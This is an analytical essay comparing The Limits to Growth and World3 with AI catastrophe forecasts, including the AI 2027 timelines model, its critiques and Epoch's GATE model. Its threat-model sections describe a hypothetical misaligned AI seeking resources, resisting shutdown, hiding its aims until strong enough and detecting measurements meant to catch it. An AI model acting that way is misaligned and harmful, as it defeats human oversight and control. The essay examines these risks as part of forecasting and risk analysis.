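# How Forecasts of Resource Limits Differ from Forecasts of AI Catastrophe

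## The two kinds of forecast and why they are compared

A resource-limit forecast describes what will happen when growing use meets a finite supply of materials, land or capacity to absorb pollution. The best known is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), in which Meadows, Meadows and colleagues used a computer model to warn that growth in population and industry could end in collapse. An AI catastrophe forecast is a prediction that advanced artificial intelligence will cause, or has some chance of causing, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who argue about AI often cite *The Limits to Growth*, some as a warning that readers misunderstood and others as a prediction that failed.

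### The origin and conclusions of *The Limits to Growth*

The book grew out of the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, economists, industrialists and civil servants. Thirty of them, from ten countries, first met in Rome in April 1968 at the urging of Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager. They thought that poverty, pollution, urban spread and inflation interacted so closely that governments could no longer deal with them one at a time. In 1970 the engineer Jay Forrester, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attended one of the Club's meetings. Forrester had already used control engineering's ideas about feedback to model companies and cities, and according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), he sketched a model of the whole world on the flight home. He later published his own version. His former student Dennis Meadows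 assembled a team for the Club, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation, and the team's version became World3. Four team members, Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, wrote the book for general readers and left the equations to a technical report.

*The Limits to Growth* drew three conclusions. The first was that if growth in population, industrialisation, pollution, food production and resource depletion continued unchanged, the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years, most probably resulting in "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in both population and industrial capacity. The second was that people could alter these trends and establish a stable economy that met everyone's basic needs. The third was that the sooner they began, the better their chances would be.

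People have disputed ever since how much that "if" qualifies the forecast. Meadows and colleagues compared their aim to predicting that a ball thrown straight up will rise, slow and fall, which anyone can do without calculating where it will land. They denied that their graphs were exact predictions for any particular year, but they also wrote that, without major change in the present system, growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". American Scientist objects that, despite its disclaimers, the book is full of blunt statements about the future and was offered as a guide to policy.

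*The Limits to Growth* confidently predicted growth, overshoot and decline within a hundred years, but little else. That period ends in 2072, so nobody can yet say that the prediction of collapse has failed. The prediction also assumes that people don't change course, so if they do before then, nobody will ever test it. Most AI catastrophe forecasts have the same awkward property, since they concern what will happen if developers keep building more capable systems.

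### Stocks, flows and feedback

World3 links population, food production, industrial capital, non-renewable resources and pollution. It is built from stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that accumulates, such as ore in the ground or people in a country, and a flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains. American Scientist compares the model's diagram to the layout of an oil refinery, in which pipes connect the vats and the setting of each valve depends on levels elsewhere in the plant.

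In a savings account, for example, the balance is the stock and the interest is the flow. A $100 deposit at 7 percent earns $7 in the first year and $7.49 in the second, because the second year's interest is 7 percent of $107. Each rise in the balance raises the interest, which raises the balance again. This is positive feedback, which amplifies a change, and when the percentage stays constant it produces exponential growth. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so this account doubles about every ten years. After fifty years it holds about $2,950, compared with $450 if it had earned a fixed $7 a year. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does. In World3, births increase population and investment increases industry through positive loops, while deaths and the wearing out of machinery counteract that growth.

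The same arithmetic runs in reverse when growing use drains a finite stock. In 1970 the world's known reserves of chromium (reserves are the part of a deposit that is known and profitable to extract at present prices and with present technology) stood at about 775 million tons, or 420 years of use at the rate of the time. But use was growing by 2.6 percent a year. If a stock would last *s* years at constant use, and use grows at a yearly rate *r*, the stock lasts

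ln(*rs* + 1) / *r* years,

which for chromium comes to 95. Multiply the reserves by five and the answer rises only to 154. Meadows and colleagues drew from examples like this a conclusion that does a great deal of work in the book: against exponential growth, it hardly matters exactly how large the stock is. The formula is sound. It does assume that use keeps growing at the same rate until the last ton, and the authors' own more detailed chromium model, in which rising costs push buyers towards substitutes, gave 125 years.

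The "standard run" of World3, which assumes no great change in how the world economy works, shows how resource depletion could cause a wider collapse. As industry grows, it uses up the richer deposits. Mining the poorer ones takes more capital, which leaves less to invest, until investment can no longer replace worn-out machinery. Industry then shrinks, and farming and medicine shrink with it because they depend on fertiliser, pesticides and hospital equipment. Population keeps rising for a while because the parents of the next generation are already alive, then falls as death rates climb. When the team doubled the model's stock of resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead.

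Much of this depends on delay. In a separate simulation, the team had world use of the insecticide DDT start falling in 1970 and reach zero in 2000. The amount of DDT in fish kept rising for more than ten years after the decline began, and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995. A society that waits for visible harm before it acts will therefore see the harm get worse before it improves. This argument applies to delayed feedback in general, and the chemistry of DDT affects only the specific figures.

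### Three versions of the AI forecast

There are at least three different arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe. They have little in common besides their conclusion, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

In the takeover version, a misaligned agent seizes control. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put the claim in its strongest form in *Time* in 2023, in a passage that Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) quotes: if developers build an AI with more than human intelligence, the most likely outcome is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". To get there, one needs something like the following premises:

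1. Developers will build systems that surpass people at planning, persuasion and technical work, and that pursue goals over long periods.
2. At least one such system will be misaligned, and its developers will fail to notice or correct this in time.
3. Gaining resources, or avoiding shutdown, will help that system to achieve its aims.
4. Its advantage will be large enough to overcome human resistance.

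Someone who rejects any one of these can reject the argument. To illustrate, someone who gives each of them an 80 percent chance, supposing the earlier ones are true, gives all four together about 41 percent, which is far from certain but still alarming. This is one reason AI catastrophe forecasts range from "most likely" to "a small chance that would be reckless to ignore", and why an objection to Yudkowsky's wording does not necessarily apply to the more modest claim.

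Critics tend to attack the premises about ability. The Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* describes the imagined superintelligence as a "quasi-magical entity" that outsmarts people by deception, force or persuasion. Proponents put more stress on agency. *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, from CASSE, an organisation that campaigns for an economy without growth, gives autonomy as the main difference between today's relatively safe narrow systems and a dangerous general one. The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different premises. A system could be very clever but have no goals of its own, in which case the argument would fail before it reached resources or shutdown.

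The takeoff version is about how fast AI could improve. A sceptical blog post, *you can ignore that ai 2027 forecast*, lists the steps: AI becomes as good as the best people at programming and research, AI research needs less and less human effort, the systems become able to improve themselves reliably, and their abilities grow exponentially until they exceed human ability in general. The post criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario in which this happens within a few years.

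The loop is the savings account again, with ability as the balance and research progress as the interest. But a positive loop alone does not determine how fast the balance grows. If the interest rate halves whenever the balance doubles, as it might if each new discovery were harder to find than the last, the account earns $7 every year and grows in a straight line. If the rate instead doubles whenever the balance doubles, continuous compounding would make the balance infinite in a little over fourteen years, so in practice some other limit would stop the growth first. The argument therefore needs a premise, often left out of its summaries, that improvements in AI speed up further improvement faster than the remaining problems get harder, and that shortages of computing power or time for experiments do not hold the process back. Growth of this faster kind has happened before. World population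 growth rose from about 0.3 percent a year in 1650 to 2.1 percent in 1970, a curve that Meadows and colleagues called "super-exponential", though the rate has fallen since.

A very abrupt takeoff would make the other two versions more dangerous, because people would have less time to find and correct mistakes. It would not be a catastrophe by itself, since the harm would still have to come from one of those two versions.

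In the gradual version, companies, governments and armies hand over one task after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and those that refuse fall behind. Over time, institutions stop needing people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so lose much of their reason to heed them. By the time this is obvious, so much depends on the machines that switching them off would do too much damage. In a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, warned of minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". AI could make people obsolete and replace them without any plot. This version requires AI that can replace people across most of the economy and the state, competition strong enough to punish restraint, institutions that serve people largely because they depend on them, and a point after which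 reversal would do too much damage. It does not require a seizure of power, deception, or any single system more powerful than humanity.

CASSE names a geopolitical arms race as one of the forces behind AI development, alongside the returns from replacing human labour. The older literature on collapse contains a similar premise about competition. In *The collapse of complex societies*, Butterick recounts the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's 1988 argument that a country could in principle slow its own growth to avoid a later collapse, but would then expose itself to domination by a rival.

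### Who makes the comparison

People on both sides of the AI debate have compared these forecasts. *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material*, written in 2013 by a contributor to a project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI risk, reports that both critics and sympathisers had misrepresented the book. The notes also compare the book's authors to the institute, saying that both faced a threat that was unprecedented in scale and could arrive with little warning. Butterick likewise treats the book as a serious forerunner of today's "AI doomers". Critics use the comparison against those who warn of AI catastrophe. Pessimists Archive compared Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass starvation, and CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* puts warnings of AI extinction after a list of failed alarms that includes the population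 bomb and peak oil. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) includes resource depletion and AI among many predicted technological apocalypses, none of which has come, although it grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which deserves separate judgement.

That concession matters a good deal. If each prediction needs its own evaluation, it is not obvious what the length of the parade adds.

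### When a lesson carries over

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the standard form of an argument from analogy. Two cases are alike in certain known respects, and the familiar case has a further feature, so the other case probably has it too. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued in this way that other planets might support life, since they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, as the Earth does. These resemblances are real, but Reid had not shown that any of them makes a planet habitable. In the philosopher Mary Hesse's terms, he identified "horizontal" relations of likeness between two cases but did not examine the "vertical" relations within each case, such as cause and effect.

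A lesson from the resource case applies to AI only if the feature that produced the lesson is also present in the AI case. If that feature is missing, the two cases have a structural disanalogy, which is a difference in how two systems work, or in what anyone can know about them, that stops a conclusion about one from applying to the other. The difference in weight between ore and software, for example, matters only if the lesson depends on weight.

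The DDT simulation shows how the test works. Its lesson was that controls which wait for visible harm come too late, because the symptom appears long after the cause. Such a delay is plausible in the gradual version of the AI forecast, where dependence builds up while everything still seems to go well. A delay could also exist in the takeover version, because the system might conceal its aims until it was strong enough to act on them. The lesson may hold in both cases, but the remedy would differ, since measuring earlier and more often helps less against a system that can detect the measurements than against a chemical with delayed effects.

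One might object that the test is too strict. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. On that view, a long record of failed apocalypses counts against the next one even if nobody can explain the failures. The objection has some merit, since insurers set premiums from a reference class, the set of past cases taken as comparable, without a theory of each accident. But choosing the class requires a guess about what the cases have in common. Palladium's remark that the demand for techno-apocalypses exceeds the supply rests on a guess that the common feature is in the people who make and spread such forecasts. That could well be right, and the lesson would then pass the test, since people make and spread AI forecasts as well. It would be a reason to distrust their confidence, but it would not be evidence about whether a misaligned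 system can be controlled.

Four differences between the cases come up most often, and all of them look firmer from a distance than they do close up.

Ore is a physical stock, whereas an AI system may be an agent. A misaligned agent would be a strategic hazard, meaning a source of harm that can anticipate and respond to attempts to measure or prevent it, as an ore body or a pollutant cannot. If advanced AI is like this, much of what people learned from measuring resources will not apply to it. But among forecasts of AI catastrophe, only those of a takeover require this assumption, and resource systems have always included people who act strategically. In 1972 Meadows and colleagues pointed to the nationalisation of South American mines and Middle Eastern producers' pressure for higher oil prices, and thought that such politics might limit supply long before geology did.

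Speed does not cleanly separate the two kinds of forecast, although people also contrast slow depletion with sudden takeover. Suddenness was one of the main points of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used a French riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in thirty days. On the twenty-ninth day, half the pond is still clear. One version of the AI forecast, meanwhile, is gradual. A better question may be whether symptoms come before the crisis. *The Limits to Growth* predicted that they would, at least for food, because prices would rise and some people would go hungry well before the land ran out. Whether an AI takeoff or takeover would give comparable notice is one of the things people disagree about most.

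The two kinds of forecast also differ in whether the thing they concern already exists. Geologists could sample chromium ore in 1972, but nobody can yet examine an AI system able to overpower humanity. Still, the resource forecasters also had to make assumptions about conditions they had never observed. They admitted to "almost no knowledge" of how much pollution the Earth could absorb. They drew several possible curves for the effect of pollution on how long people live, and chose one in which a tenfold increase in pollution did almost nothing and a hundredfold increase did great damage. AI researchers can experiment on existing systems, from which more dangerous ones might be developed. Both kinds of forecast are difficult because they extend results beyond the range that people can observe.

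The last difference is that pollution was an unintended by-product, so a factory could fit a filter and keep making its product, whereas more capable AI is the product itself, and CASSE notes that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars to get it. But industrial growth was also intended, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) called for restraining it. Misalignment, for its part, is a by-product that most developers would gladly remove if they knew how. It is therefore unclear whether making AI safe is more like fitting a filter, which costs money but leaves the business intact, or like limiting the number of factories.

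## Simulation models of collapse and of AI progress

Forecasters of resource limits and of AI catastrophe have both built computer models, and both groups' critics have complained that the models only return what their makers put in. The complaint is partly fair, because a simulation provides no evidence that its assumptions are true. But it does work out what follows from them, which is useful because people are bad at tracing feedback and delay in their heads. It helps to find the few assumptions that determine the result and check how good the evidence for them is.

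### How World3 produces a collapse

World3 has about 150 equations. A columnist for American Scientist who translated the program line by line into JavaScript counted 12 that update stocks and 21 that set flows. The rest are auxiliary equations, which carry information between parts of the model, such as the effect of health services on life expectancy.

The stock equations are bookkeeping: each year they add the inflow and subtract the outflow. Non-renewable resources have no inflow, and people drain them at a rate equal to population times use per head:

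*R*(next year) = *R*(this year) − *N* × *u*

Here *R* is the amount of resources remaining, which can never rise, *N* is the population, and *u* is the yearly resource use per person, which rises with industrial output per person.

Industry gets into trouble long before *R* reaches zero, because poorer deposits take more machinery to work. Let *K* be industrial capital, *f* the share of it that mining and drilling tie up, and *v* the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year. Then

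output = *K* × (1 − *f*) / *v*

The model takes *f* from a table. Its value is small while resources are plentiful and rises steeply once about half of them are gone. Suppose that *v* is 3 and that machinery lasts fourteen years, so industry must replace a fourteenth of its capital every year to stay the same size. Replacement then takes about 23 percent of output when *f* is 5 percent, 43 percent when *f* is 50 percent, and 71 percent when *f* is 70 percent. That last figure leaves little for fertiliser, hospitals or anything else. If *f* rose above about 79 percent, industry would shrink even if it reinvested all its output.

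If use grows at a constant rate *r*, the depletion formula given earlier for chromium implies that doubling the initial resources makes them last at most ln 2 / *r* years longer, the time use takes to double. At 4 percent growth, that is about seventeen years. In World3, industry also grows much larger in those extra years, and its pollution causes a collapse that American Scientist calls even harsher than the first.

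The pollution stock follows the same bookkeeping. In simplified form,

*P*(next year) = *P*(this year) + *G* − *P* / *a*

where *P* is the pollution now doing harm, *G* is pollution that people released some years ago and that is only now taking effect, and *a* is the time that natural processes need to absorb it. The delay in *G* matters a great deal. If emissions double every ten years and take twenty years to act, the pollution arriving today is only a quarter of what people are releasing today, so arrivals will quadruple even if emissions stop growing at once. Heavy pollution also lengthens *a*, because it damages the processes that remove it. If *a* doubled whenever *P* doubled, nature would absorb the same amount every year however much pollution there was, and anything people released above that amount would pile up without end.

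So the collapse does not depend on ore in particular. It happens because population and capital grow exponentially, the limits stay fixed or get worse with damage, and the warning comes late. If one limit is removed, growth continues until it reaches the next. *New truths begin as heresies* (Lane, 2019) quotes Jay Forrester, whose World2 was the forerunner of World3, drawing the lesson that people can choose their own limits or let nature choose for them. Whether this is right depends on how fast people can push the limits back, which the equations above leave out.

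### Harms that grow and remedies that do not

In 1972, Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, objected that *The Limits to Growth* let population, capital and pollution grow exponentially, but let the technologies for finding resources and controlling pollution improve only in single steps, if at all.

Suppose that industry grows at a rate *r* and emits a constant amount of pollution per unit of output. A single improvement that cuts pollution per unit by three quarters delays any given level of emissions by two doublings of industry, or twenty years if industry doubles every ten. Emissions still grow at rate *r* afterward, so a larger one-time cut would only lengthen the delay. But if pollution per unit falls at a rate *g* every year, emissions grow at only *r* − *g*, and they stop growing once *g* reaches *r*.

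*Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976), a survey of the early debate, reports that the 1972 team treated a cut to one-fourth of the 1970 level as the best that pollution control could achieve, and that critics saw no reason to stop there. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) describes a scenario in a later version of the model that combines doubled resources with exceptionally fast development and adoption of technology. Industrial output still declines in the end because the technology becomes so expensive, but there is no collapse. This result supports much of Kneese and Ridker's criticism, though it doesn't show that growth can continue without limit.

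The team was cautious because remedies come only after people notice a problem. In *Models of Doom* (1973), the fullest of the early critiques, a group at the University of Sussex argued that people would notice, because pollution becomes intolerable locally first and voters then demand action. One contributor, Marie Jahoda, pointed out that human arrangements have often changed abruptly. Hecox replies that the critics never explained why they could ignore the time a society takes to recognise a harm that will appear only years later.

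Both sides seem right about different pollutants. City smoke is visible and clears soon after people stop producing it, whereas DDT levels in fish keep rising for years after people stop using it. World3 could not represent this difference because it merged everything from pesticides to nuclear waste into one variable. The Sussex group complained that this drew attention away from urgent problems that people could still solve and towards an imaginary race against global asphyxiation. The merging also affects the forecast, because it gives all pollution a delay that only some pollutants have.

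### Sensitivity tests, backward runs and missing data

Two members of the Sussex group, the physicist Sam Cole and the mathematician Robert Curnow, tested how much the results of World2 and World3 depended on the chosen numbers. According to a 2026 essay, *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, they found both models highly sensitive to those numbers and concluded that the assumptions produced the collapse. They also ran the models backwards from the present and got an unrealistic past. When they started a run in 1850 instead of 1900, the collapse came in 1970.

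The backward run is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a good model can fail when run backwards. If half of any pollution disappears every two years, an error in the starting figure soon fades when the model runs forwards but doubles every two years when it runs backwards. An error of 1 percent in 1970 would grow to about 1,000 percent by 1950.

The significance of the 1850 run depends on the starting figures Cole and Curnow used. World3's equations mostly ignore the calendar, so anyone who starts the model fifty years early with the same figures will get much the same curves fifty years early and learn nothing. If they used realistic figures for 1850, the result counts seriously against the model. Guliyeva and colleagues, who put the shift at twenty years, reply that moving the start requires recalibrating all the numbers to the known history. That is a reasonable defence of the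 1900 run, but if the numbers need adjusting for each period, nobody can be sure that the ones that suited 1900 to 1970 will still hold in 2050.

The *Limits* team replied in "A Response to Sussex", a chapter in the American edition of the Sussex book. The team attributed much of the disagreement to whether people see humanity as a species clever enough to overcome any limit or as one species among many that must live within limits. This explanation was probably right, but identifying a difference in outlook does not establish the value of *g*.

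In "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" (1973), William Nordhaus, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, criticized Forrester's World2 model for lacking an empirical basis. Readers took the criticism to apply to World3 as well. Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018), a hostile account by the chemist Ugo Bardi, quotes Nordhaus's central charge: "Not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies." Nordhaus plotted birth rates in several countries against national income, compared them with the curve that Forrester's model seemed to imply, and found that the two did not match.

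Forrester replied that Nordhaus had plotted a single equation with food, crowding and pollution held constant, although real countries differ in all of these. When Forrester ran the whole model, its birth rates broadly agreed with the data. His argument on this point was stronger than Nordhaus's. But the whole model's agreement with one trend is little evidence that its separate equations are correct, because many different sets of equations would give the same overall result.

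Bardi also argues that Newton arrived at the law of gravitation by a plausible guess and then checked it against the planets, so Nordhaus's criticism would apply to Newton too. This comparison is too favorable to World3, because Newton's law had only one constant to adjust and predicted the positions of planets closely. World3 has more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values, and American Scientist found no statistical analysis of their errors. Donella Meadows herself wrote in 1982 that some of the numbers were pure guesses, though she had much more confidence in the model's feedback structure.

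In a second paper, Nordhaus (1992) acknowledged that the team had calibrated some equations to data, and objected instead that nobody, "either authors or critics", had fully understood how so complicated a model behaved. This may be the more lasting criticism. World3 had about three times as many equations as World2 and reached essentially the same conclusions. The team took this agreement as a sign that the conclusions were robust, but it is just as easy to explain if the new equations did not change the old assumptions about growth and limits.

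Outsiders could not easily find out which explanation was right. The team gave drafts of its technical report to a few groups of critics, including the one at Sussex, but Hecox records that the public did not get the report until more than two and a half years after the book appeared. By then people had long been arguing about the graphs. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Dennis Meadows had overstated how well suited the model was to guiding policy.

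### The AI 2027 timelines model

One of the supporting forecasts for the scenario *AI 2027* estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the forecast's two methods extends a trend in time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The *AI 2027* team used a stricter version that requires success 80 percent of the time.

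The team divided most of its probability between two curves. On the exponential curve, the horizon *H* doubles every *T* months from its starting value *H*₀:

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

On the "superexponential" curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before by a fixed fraction *α*, which the team set at 10 percent. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the second takes about 4.1 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. The first *n* doublings together take

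*T* × (1 − (1 − *α*)^*n*) / *α* months.

As *n* grows, this total approaches *T*/*α*, which here is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and the horizon is infinite at the end of them.

Both curves start at a horizon of 15 minutes and diverge slowly at first, then very fast. After three years, the exponential curve reaches 64 hours, while the superexponential curve reaches about 9,900 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. The superexponential curve reaches infinity nine months later.

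*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, sharply criticizes the model. The wait until the time horizon becomes infinite is *T*/*α*, which does not include the starting horizon, so the date would be the same even if today's AI could do only a nanosecond of work. The wait does depend on *α*, but the original model gave *α* no uncertainty. An *α* of 5 percent would make the wait 90 months, and 15 percent would make it 30. As titotal noticed, the caption of a graph the team had published gave 15 percent, while the model used 10.

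Even the "exponential" curve bends upwards in practice, because the model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research. It multiplies the pace of progress in algorithms by a factor that starts at about 1.1 and, on the median estimate of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. If *x* is the fraction of the way there, the factor is

1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^*x*

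and the model averages this with 1, because computing power gets no such boost. By that formula, progress that would take ten years at the 2024 pace takes a little over five. This is a large effect from two numbers, one of which describes a system that did not exist.

Like the Sussex group, titotal ran the model backwards. The formula implied that research in 2022 moved at about 0.6 times its 2024 pace, although one of the forecasters had guessed that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent since 2022. This was a fairer test than the backward runs of World3, because errors shrink instead of exploding when growth runs in reverse. A bad fit to the past is therefore evidence of a flaw in the model.

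The existing data also could not show which curve was correct. Alongside a superexponential curve fitted to METR's 11 data points, titotal drew another that had the same number of adjustable parameters and fitted about equally well. By 2030, the superexponential curve reached an infinite horizon, while the other reached a horizon of a few months. A wider set of six curves included this second one and gave a plausible story for each. Their dates for the superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never.

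### The authors' reply

The team first replied in comments and then, in December 2025, at length, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It accepted several points and paid titotal $500 for them. The poor backward fit, it said, came largely from a bug. Correcting everything that titotal and another critic had found, along with a few improvements of the team's own, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30. (In November 2026 the team sharply shortened its forecasts again.)

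It conceded nothing about the shape of the curve. It said that its original 45 percent weight on superexponential growth was too low, and offered two arguments.

One argument starts from the definition of a time horizon, which compares AI with people. An AI that could do every task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing and research, the horizon must reach infinity at some finite point, which an exponential curve never does. The other argument is that long projects depend on planning, splitting up work and catching one's own mistakes, and these skills are much the same for a one-year project as for a two-year one. Going from one year to two should therefore take less improvement than going from one minute to two, which depends more on specialised knowledge.

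The first argument is stronger than titotal allowed. He objected that an infinite horizon makes no sense, because even a person given near-endless time could accomplish a great deal. But the team uses the term to mean only that the AI doesn't fall behind people as tasks get longer, not that its ability is unlimited. However, the argument doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend. The team concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, and Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial only once horizons reached weeks or months. The argument therefore supports a bend somewhere, but it gives no particular support to doublings that have been getting 10 percent shorter since 2025.

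The second argument could go either way. Long projects may require the same skills, but as titotal points out, an AI has far fewer worked examples of year-long projects to learn from than of hour-long ones. To choose a value, Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of various doublings without looking at the value his estimates would produce. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling was about 7 percent easier than the last, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 30 percent. The team chose 8 percent for its next model. No one's intuition can distinguish 8 percent from 10, but with a first doubling of 4.5 months, moving from 10 percent to 8 delays the point of infinity from 45 months to 56.

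AI Futures Project answered the nanosecond objection by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, since the speed of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This answer is consistent and removes the absurdity. It also confirms that, given the form of the curve, the forecast depends almost entirely on how fast horizons are doubling now and how quickly that rate is changing.

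The model's second method shows how detail can obscure this. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, to estimate when they would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. An S-shaped curve needs a ceiling, which the team set at 2.0. The team reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference, but all of these are above 1.5, and a curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never have reached that score. When titotal read the code, the fitted curve was not in it. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand. Lifland replied that the fit had informed those dates, that forecasters should use judgement to adjust a curve's results, and that the write-up should have been clearer. The forecasters' judgement may well have been good, but a reader who saw the fitted curve would have thought that the dates were calculated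 from the data.

### GATE and the last few tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built a model called GATE (2025) to study the broader question of how automation would affect the whole economy. In the model, investment buys computing power, which together with better algorithms makes it possible to train more capable AI. More capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. That raises output, some of which is reinvested in computing power and research. Growth compounds as it does in a savings account, but GATE adds economists' assumptions about how people save and invest.

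The central equation combines the economy's tasks into total output. In simplified form,

*Y* = [∫ *x*(*i*)^*ρ* *di*]^(1/*ρ*)

where *x*(*i*) is the amount of task *i* that workers or machines perform, and *ρ* sets how well extra work on one task can make up for too little of another. When *ρ* is far below zero, the tasks are like the parts of a car, and extra wheels are no use without engines.

In that extreme case, if AI does 90 percent of tasks in unlimited quantity, all the workers can move to the remaining tenth and do ten times as much of it as before, so total output can rise at most tenfold. At 99 percent the limit is a hundredfold. At 100 percent human labour no longer limits output, and growth depends on how fast the economy can build machines. The results therefore depend heavily on how easily tasks substitute for one another and on how much computing full automation requires.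 GATE lets users set these values, which makes the dependence easier to see than in the *AI 2027* write-up, but the right values are no easier to find.

### Is a doubtful model better than none?

Forrester and the AI forecasters defended their models in much the same way. Forrester said that everyone already makes decisions with a model, usually a vague mental one, and that a computer model at least lets others examine its assumptions. AI Futures Project says that the alternative to modelling is "vibes". Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about the future of AI, and refusing to name a number only hides the assumption. A person who ignores the question may be assuming that advanced AI is far away, while one who avoids any costly commitment may be assuming that it could come soon.

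Critics found the bug in the *AI 2027* model because its code was public, and fixing that bug alone pushed the median date back by about nine months. This is a good argument for publishing models, but a weaker one for relying on them. In the comments on titotal's critique, JWS cited Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and argued that a bad formal model can be worse than none. *Limits to Simulated Growth* (Recht, 2026) describes how that can happen. People who can adjust a simulation's settings and watch the results change come to trust it more, although doing so tests nothing. Recht adds that if small changes in a system can have surprising effects, as Forrester believed, then so can one poor modelling choice.

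A simple precaution is to reduce a model to its assumptions about growth and see whether the main result survives. In all three models, a few lines of algebra reproduce most of the main result. This does not make the growth assumptions wrong, since any model's result depends on some assumptions. But adding a hundred more equations does little to make those assumptions more credible, and a test that varies only the less important numbers does not make them more credible at all.

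### A finite stock against open-ended growth

In World3, total future use of a nonrenewable resource cannot exceed the current stock, whatever the values of the other variables. The AI models have no equivalent constraint. Constant use of such a resource must therefore end, and growing use must end sooner. American Scientist distinguishes the model's stock and flow equations, which are constrained by conservation laws, from its auxiliary equations, which can take almost any form. The critics' best objections were to the auxiliary equations, and to treating a resource as fixed when prices and substitutes can change what counts as a resource.

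Almost none of the quantities in a model of AI progress are limited by a fixed stock. A time horizon is not used up, and although discovering one algorithm may make the next harder to find, there is no known total to subtract it from. Conservation laws therefore cannot rule out either a horizon that becomes infinite in 2029 or one that stalls at ten hours. Models of AI progress lack the one part of the 1972 argument that did not depend on anyone's judgement, which was subtracting use from a finite stock.

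AI does have physical inputs. Guliyeva and colleagues added data centres to World3 as a source of pollution and found that pollution rose. They took this as a sign that the model could handle the question, but the rise followed from their own assumption that data centres pollute. A shortage of ore brings on the collapse in World3, whereas a shortage of chips or electricity would delay dangerous AI. Someone who believes that people are good at getting round shortages therefore has reason to worry less about the collapse in *The Limits to Growth* and more about a rapid AI takeoff.

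The models also differ in whether they simulate the catastrophe itself. World3 does, with food, crowding, pollution and health services setting the death rate. The *AI 2027* timelines model stops when a superhuman coder arrives, and GATE produces economic quantities such as output and investment, so neither includes a takeover. If titotal is right about every equation in the *AI 2027* model, it no longer supports a date for the forecast, but the premises about misalignment and control are unaffected, as they would be if the model were exactly right.

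To include the harm in the model, someone would have to specify how likely developers are to lose control of a system at each level of ability. *Limits* faced a similar problem in modeling how pollution affects human life, and settled it by drawing several curves and choosing one.

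## Measured trends in resources, pollution and AI capability

Published figures for how much ore is left depend on prices and on how hard companies have looked for it. They are therefore a weaker measure of what remains than people often assume when they contrast resource forecasts with AI forecasts. It is mostly true that nobody can measure how close an AI system is to causing a catastrophe.

### Reserves as an economic quantity

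Reserves are deposits that companies could mine at a profit today. Resources also include deposits that are too poor or too remote to be worth mining now, and deposits that geologists expect to exist but have not found. Ore becomes part of reserves when someone drills it, when the price rises, or when extraction becomes cheaper, and a fall in price can take it out again. Mining reduces reserves, but these additions can be larger than the amount mined.

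The static reserve index, the *s* in the depletion formula given earlier, is reserves divided by yearly use. The table compares figures from *The Limits to Growth* (1972), converted to tonnes, with those in the US Geological Survey's summary for 2025. The last column is a rough sum of yearly mine output.

| Metal | Reserves, 1972 (tonnes) | Index, 1972 (years) | Reserves, 2025 (tonnes) | Index, 2025 (years) | Mined in between (tonnes) |
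|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 280 million | 36 | 980 million | 43 | over 600 million |
| Gold | 11,000 | 11 | 64,000 | 19 | over 100,000 |
| Tin | 4.4 million | 17 | 4.2 million | 14 | about 12 million |

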